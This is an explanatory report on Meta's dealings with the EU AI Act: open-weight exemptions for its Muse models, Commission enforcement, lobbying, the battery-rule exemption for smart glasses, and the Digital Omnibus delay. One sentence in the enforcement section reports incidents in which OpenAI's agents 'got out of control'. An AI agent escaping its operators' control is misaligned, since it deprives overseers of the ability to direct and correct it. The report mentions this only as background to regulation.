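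Meta took longer to decide about its stronger models. In September 2026 it had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the model matched ChatGPT and Claude in coding and in financial and legal work. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's duties under the AI Act would depend on whether it published Wonder's weights.

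Three days later, Meta kept Wonder closed and released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a less advanced model for coding and agents. "We will generally not open-source our most powerful models," Wang said, citing "both safety and capabilities". Constantin's *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026) describes this as the split that the EU's exemption is built around.

That is a fair description of the policy behind the exemption, but if Meta offers Wonder in the EU, it will probably have all the duties in Articles 53 and 55 whether or not the weights are open. A closed model cannot have the exemption, and an open one loses it if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, as Wang claimed Wonder's do.

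To qualify, Muse Spark Open must have a licence that passes the Commission's test and must not pose systemic risk. Being weaker than Wonder is not enough, because a model well behind the best can still have exceeded the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, as Llama 3.1 405B did. Meta worked with Apple to make Spark Open run on two linked Mac Studio workstations, which suggests that it is much larger than Glimmer. If it is over the threshold, Meta must meet the full set of duties unless the Commission accepts that the model poses no systemic risk.

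Wang's explanation is also in tension with Kaplan's complaint about hurdles for open models. Meta now accepts that safety can be a reason not to publish the weights of a very capable model, and the AI Act applies its extra duties to open models for a similar reason. Five weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. Constantin considers Zuckerberg's view close to the opposite of Wang's policy, although Meta lets developers use Wonder through its own service.

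### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on GPAI providers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, the maximum fine would have been close to $5 billion.

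The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about cybersecurity, access for outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. Developers of open models will find the question about monitoring hardest to answer. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral did not immediately reply when asked whether they were among them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

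The Commission became more outspoken in September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents got out of control. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Such an order would work against Muse Wonder, which runs on servers Meta controls. For Muse Spark Open, it could stop new downloads but would not affect the copies people already have.

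By October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies had signed the Code, but this did not keep the Commission from scrutinizing them after the incidents.

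## Competitiveness, simplification and the delay of the AI Act

Reinisch has spoken publicly about whether Europe can compete in AI at all and how far its laws hinder it, a broader question than the Code of Practice. Adopt AI's programme entry *From Regulation to Realization* (2025) lists a 15-minute talk by him at a conference in the Grand Palais in Paris on 25 November 2025, on how Europe could "compete and win in the age of AI". No transcript seems to be public. He stated his views most fully in his opening speech at a Meta event in Brussels on 24 March 2026.

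### "A relevance crisis"

The guests at Meta's Brussels AI Symposium included Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, and Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU. Reinisch began with what he called "uncomfortable truths". He said the race to build the most advanced AI is becoming a contest between the United States and China, and will help determine whether "Western democratic values" are part of the technology. He added that Europe could not even count on third place, because India and the Middle East were investing heavily and adopting AI fast.

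He then took up two common answers, technological sovereignty and simplification. Technological sovereignty is the idea that Europe should control the technology it depends on. He saw a case for some of it, but thought Europe would miss its moment if it waited until it could "replicate every layer of the stack". He thought Europe had "a relevance crisis" more than a sovereignty crisis. Simplification means fewer and lighter EU rules. He called it "absolutely the right goal" but its execution "underwhelming", and asked what anyone could expect when the people reforming the rules had often just written them.

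Reinisch's own "third way" was for Europe to build on its strengths in science, design and engineering, and on its ability to turn technology into products that people trust. His model was Meta's partnership on AI glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the maker of Ray-Ban.

A government can want a European alternative for the services it most needs without wanting to build everything itself. Reinisch treats sovereignty as building everything, which makes it easy to reject. In 2024 Meta itself gave governments a reason to want such alternatives when it withheld its multimodal Llama models from European developers. In the partnership he praises, the European company contributes the eyewear and Meta the AI. That may suit both companies, but it leaves Europe dependent on an American supplier for the AI, which was the subject of his speech.

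Reinisch also did not explain how democratic values get into AI. One obvious way, which the EU had chosen, is through laws passed by an elected parliament. He never mentioned the AI Act, open models or safety risks from advanced AI. A short welcome speech can't cover everything, but those were the main subjects of Meta's dispute with Brussels.

### The battery in the glasses

His one concrete example of a harmful rule concerned batteries, not AI. Under the EU's 2023 Batteries Regulation, most portable devices that reach the market after February 2027 must have batteries that users can remove and replace themselves. Products that break the rule risk recalls and bans, as The Star's *The EU’s biggest test for device makers* (2026) explains. The EU wanted devices to last longer and people to hand in more old batteries for recycling.

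Reinisch said the requirement for replaceable batteries did not "fit the reality of this new category". A replaceable battery needs a door, which would make the glasses larger, according to PetaPixel's *Meta’s Ray-Ban Display Glasses Faces Hold Up in Europe Over Removeable Battery* (2026). Meta was seeking an exemption. Leonardo Veneziani of the tech association CCIA, which Meta supports, said such wearables barely existed when legislators debated the law.

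This is a reasonable complaint, but the rule was still eleven months away when Reinisch spoke. In January, Meta had paused the international launch of its Ray-Ban Display glasses because of supply problems. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that supply, the battery rule and AI rules were all delaying the European launch. 9colonne's *EU regulations slow Meta Essilux smart glasses rollout* reported that Puzder called the EU the "only one place in the world" where the glasses could not be sold, but Meta was selling them only in the United States. Still, Meta had little reason to launch a product in Europe that it might have to redesign within a year.

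The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 14.7.2026* (2026), adopted on 14 July 2026, creates an exemption that allows some wearables to have batteries only independent professionals can replace. To qualify, a device must be at risk of losing safety, durability or water resistance if users open it. It must also either be too small for users to handle the battery safely or need a compact, sealed case to work properly. The text gives smart glasses as an example of a wearable but limits the exemption to cases where the safety of the user and the device requires it. Meta therefore cannot rely on slimness or the "impeccable Italian design" that Reinisch praised. Parliament and the member states had two months to object, according to MLex's *Smartwatches, other products exempted from EU user battery replacement rules* (2026).

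The Commission denied giving in to pressure, and TNW's *Nintendo is pulling a console from Europe over battery rules* found that the timetable supported the denial. The Commission had invited applications for exemptions in early 2025 and consulted experts on a draft in December and the following February, before Reinisch or Puzder spoke. The speech therefore cannot have prompted the exemption, but earlier lobbying could have. Meta met the cabinet of the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, on 7 November 2025. Minutes released to Fanta (2025), in *Meeting between Roswall cabinet and Meta on 7/11/2025*, also name EssilorLuxottica. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called the exemption "a dangerous precedent" and wanted exceptions to rest on technical and safety evidence.

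Reinisch was right that the rule suited small wearables badly, and the Commission came to agree. But this weakens his complaint about leaving reform to the people who wrote the rules, because the Commission had proposed the regulation and then corrected it before it applied to any glasses. The correction took about seventeen months from the call for applications, which is slow for a company that releases new hardware every year.

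### What Meta asked governments for

Meta was more direct about the AI Act in its dealings with governments. Germany's public register of lobbying lists the company's demands. The most important, in Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025), was a pause in implementing the Act. Meta also asked for more time before enforcement and for a better fit with EU copyright law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It sent its first paper to the digital ministry on 19 May 2025, then approached members of the Bundestag and the economy ministry. It sent the digital ministry another paper on 26 March 2026, two days after Reinisch's speech.

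Meta had refused to sign the Code of Practice, but it also wanted the Code revised, along with the Commission's guidelines and templates for GPAI providers, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025). It wanted Germany's implementing law to add nothing to the Act and to make the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates telecoms, the supervisor (Lobbyregister's *Einführung eines Nationalen Umsetzungsgesetzes zum EU KI-Gesetz* (2025)).

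In Ireland, Meta's requests were broader. At a meeting on 5 March 2025, it asked Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, for a pause on all new regulation of the technology sector and for simpler existing rules, according to records obtained by The Irish Times. It suggested that Ireland use its 2026 presidency of the Council to make the EU "better for business". On 7 May, Dualta Ó Broin, Meta's chief lobbyist in Ireland, wrote to Burke about a €200 million fine over Meta's advertising model, saying that the company was urging member states to "intervene". The fine was under the Digital Markets Act, so the email is not evidence of lobbying against the AI Act, but it does show Meta asking national governments to side with it against the Commission.

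Meta also put its case to a wider audience by funding a Euronews article, *Tech leaders urge Brussels to shift from compliance to competitiveness* (2025). It covers a debate on simplification with speakers from Meta and Qualcomm and the Czech ambassador to the EU. According to the publisher's notice, the funding partner has final approval.

Reinisch did not define an "ambitious enough" simplification in March, but Meta had described what it wanted to the Commission thirteen days earlier. It asked for a halt to new digital legislation until the EU had reviewed its existing laws, and for a binding duty on regulators, modelled on Britain's, to promote innovation and growth. It also wanted a shorter list of high-risk uses under the AI Act, because it thought the biometrics and employment categories could cover routine tools such as scheduling assistants.

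### From "no pause" to a postponement

On 3 July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years, for both GPAI models and high-risk systems. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education or credit, or as safety components of regulated products such as machinery. Meta did not sign the letter, but it had been asking the German government for a pause since May, and it later cited the letter in its submission to the Commission.

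The next day, Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said there would be no pause and no grace period. The GPAI duties took effect on schedule a month later.

Pressure on the other half of the request continued. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause on the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. Draghi had written the EU's most influential recent report on competitiveness, so his view carried weight in Brussels. But he did not want to pause all the rules. He thought the first bans had taken effect without major trouble, and that the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified model developers' duties. His position on the rules for model developers, which mattered most to Meta, was close to the Commission's.

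On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. One practical reason for delaying the high-risk rules was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. Under the proposal, the duties would start once standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Parliament and the governments kept those two dates in the amendment that has been in force since 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

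| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce them | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems, by use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Companies with high-risk systems gained either sixteen months or a year. Meta benefits where it offers such systems, but the Act affects it most as a developer of models, and in that role it gained no extra time. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for models began six days after the amendment took effect. The German internet industry association eco had asked for the delay to cover GPAI models too, because companies can build the same model into both high-risk and ordinary products, but legislators did not adopt the proposal.

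Meta's other requests had mixed results. The Commission did not withdraw or suspend the Code. Its proposal on legitimate interest and AI training, which would help Meta a great deal, belongs to a separate part of the package. Lobbyregister (2026) shows that on 31 August, five weeks after the amendment took effect, Meta's entry still included a request for a pause. The company may not have updated the entry, but the request was still relevant to the GPAI rules.

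Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in January 2026 that the Digital Omnibus resulted largely from lobbying by big technology companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Commission adopted some of what those companies had asked for, but Airbus and Draghi had also asked for a delay, and twenty national governments had demanded a review of EU regulation in October 2025. If Meta's lobbying had decided the outcome, the amendment would probably have postponed the duties that Meta disliked most.

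### Whether regulation explains Europe's lag

Reinisch's speech rests on the claim that barriers of its own making hold Europe back. The best-known evidence comes from Draghi's 2024 report, *The future of European competitiveness*. Draghi traced most of the gap in productivity growth between the EU and the United States to the technology sector. In fifty years nobody had built an EU company worth more than €100 billion from scratch, while the United States had produced six worth more than €1 trillion. Nearly 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He also noted that more than half of smaller companies named regulatory obstacles and administrative burdens as their greatest challenge.

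These figures show the gap and the complaints, but not how much of the gap regulation caused. Draghi did not blame regulation alone, and also called for at least €750 billion a year in additional investment and a more unified market.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes the causal claim in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that the American lead dates from long before the EU's main digital laws, so they cannot have created it. She gives four other explanations. European start-ups have to deal with many languages and national legal systems before they reach a market the size of the American one, and they find less venture capital. Harsh bankruptcy laws and a culture that punishes failure discourage European founders from taking risks. The United States has also been much better at attracting talented immigrants, who have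 founded many of its leading technology companies.

Meta's own evidence supports her more than the company acknowledges. In its submission, Meta blames regulation for the fall in Europe's share of the global market value of technology, media and telecoms companies from 30% in 2000 to 7% today. But 2000 was the peak of a stock market bubble that had inflated the value of Europe's telecoms companies, and the GDPR did not apply until 2018. Meta also reports that American investors put 34% of €1.33 trillion in venture capital into AI between 2020 and 2025, or about €450 billion, while the EU put in 18% of €252 billion, or about €45 billion. If the EU had devoted the same share to AI as the United States, it would have invested about €86 billion, still less than a fifth of the American figure. Most of the difference comes from Europe having far less venture capital overall.

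Meta has better evidence on the GDPR. It cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study, which found that American venture investment in Europe fell by more than 20% after the law took effect, and a 2026 review in *Computer Law & Security Review*, which judged the evidence on the GDPR and innovation "overwhelmingly" negative. Bradford's argument about timing does not refute this, because a law can widen a gap that it did not create. Other items in the submission are weaker. Founders who find European regulation restrictive are more likely to leave, which Meta calls "a direct causal link", but this is a correlation, and founders who already want to leave may judge the rules more harshly.

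The AI Act is too recent for much evidence of this kind. According to figures Meta cites, the EU produced three notable AI models in 2024 and the United States produced 40, but the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models did not apply that year. Companies may have held back in anticipation of them, but a shortage of capital and computing power is the simpler explanation. By mid-2025 Europe had 5% of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters, while the United States had about three-quarters.

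Meta's most interesting argument is that AI is making software much cheaper to write while the cost of complying with the law stays the same. If an application costs €50 to build and €500 to make compliant, the company writes, regulation decides whether it reaches the market. The numbers are invented, but the effect is plausible, and it would hurt small developers more than Meta. This supports keeping simple applications out of the high-risk category and giving small firms cheap ways to comply, but it has little bearing on the duties of a company that trains its own large models.

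Those who want to keep the Act intact object even to some of the relief for smaller firms. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, opposed extending small-company concessions to somewhat larger firms, because the danger of an AI system depends on what it does, not on the size of its maker. A medium-sized company's hiring tool can unfairly reject as many applicants as a large company's. The chamber also objected to making AI training for staff a recommendation instead of a duty.

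Others think deregulation is the wrong remedy for Europe's weakness. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU’s AI Power Play*, warns that it could erode democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a setter of standards, and recommends more investment and European digital infrastructure instead. ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) argues that the real problem is the lack of common international rules and that Europe should set them. Neither argument shows that every duty in the AI Act is worth its cost, but both challenge Reinisch's assumption that removing barriers would be enough to make Europe relevant, since a lighter Act would not by itself bring capital or computing power.

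The two sides share some ground on fragmentation. Bradford and Draghi both treat Europe's divided market as a major handicap, and Meta calls the failure to complete the single market the biggest barrier to competitiveness. Meta's requests on the AI Act and the GDPR would both give Brussels a larger role. The company wants the Commission to coordinate the AI Act more clearly and member states to apply it more consistently. By early 2026, 19 member states had missed the deadline for naming their authorities. Meta also wants the Commission to have central power over how regulators interpret the GDPR.
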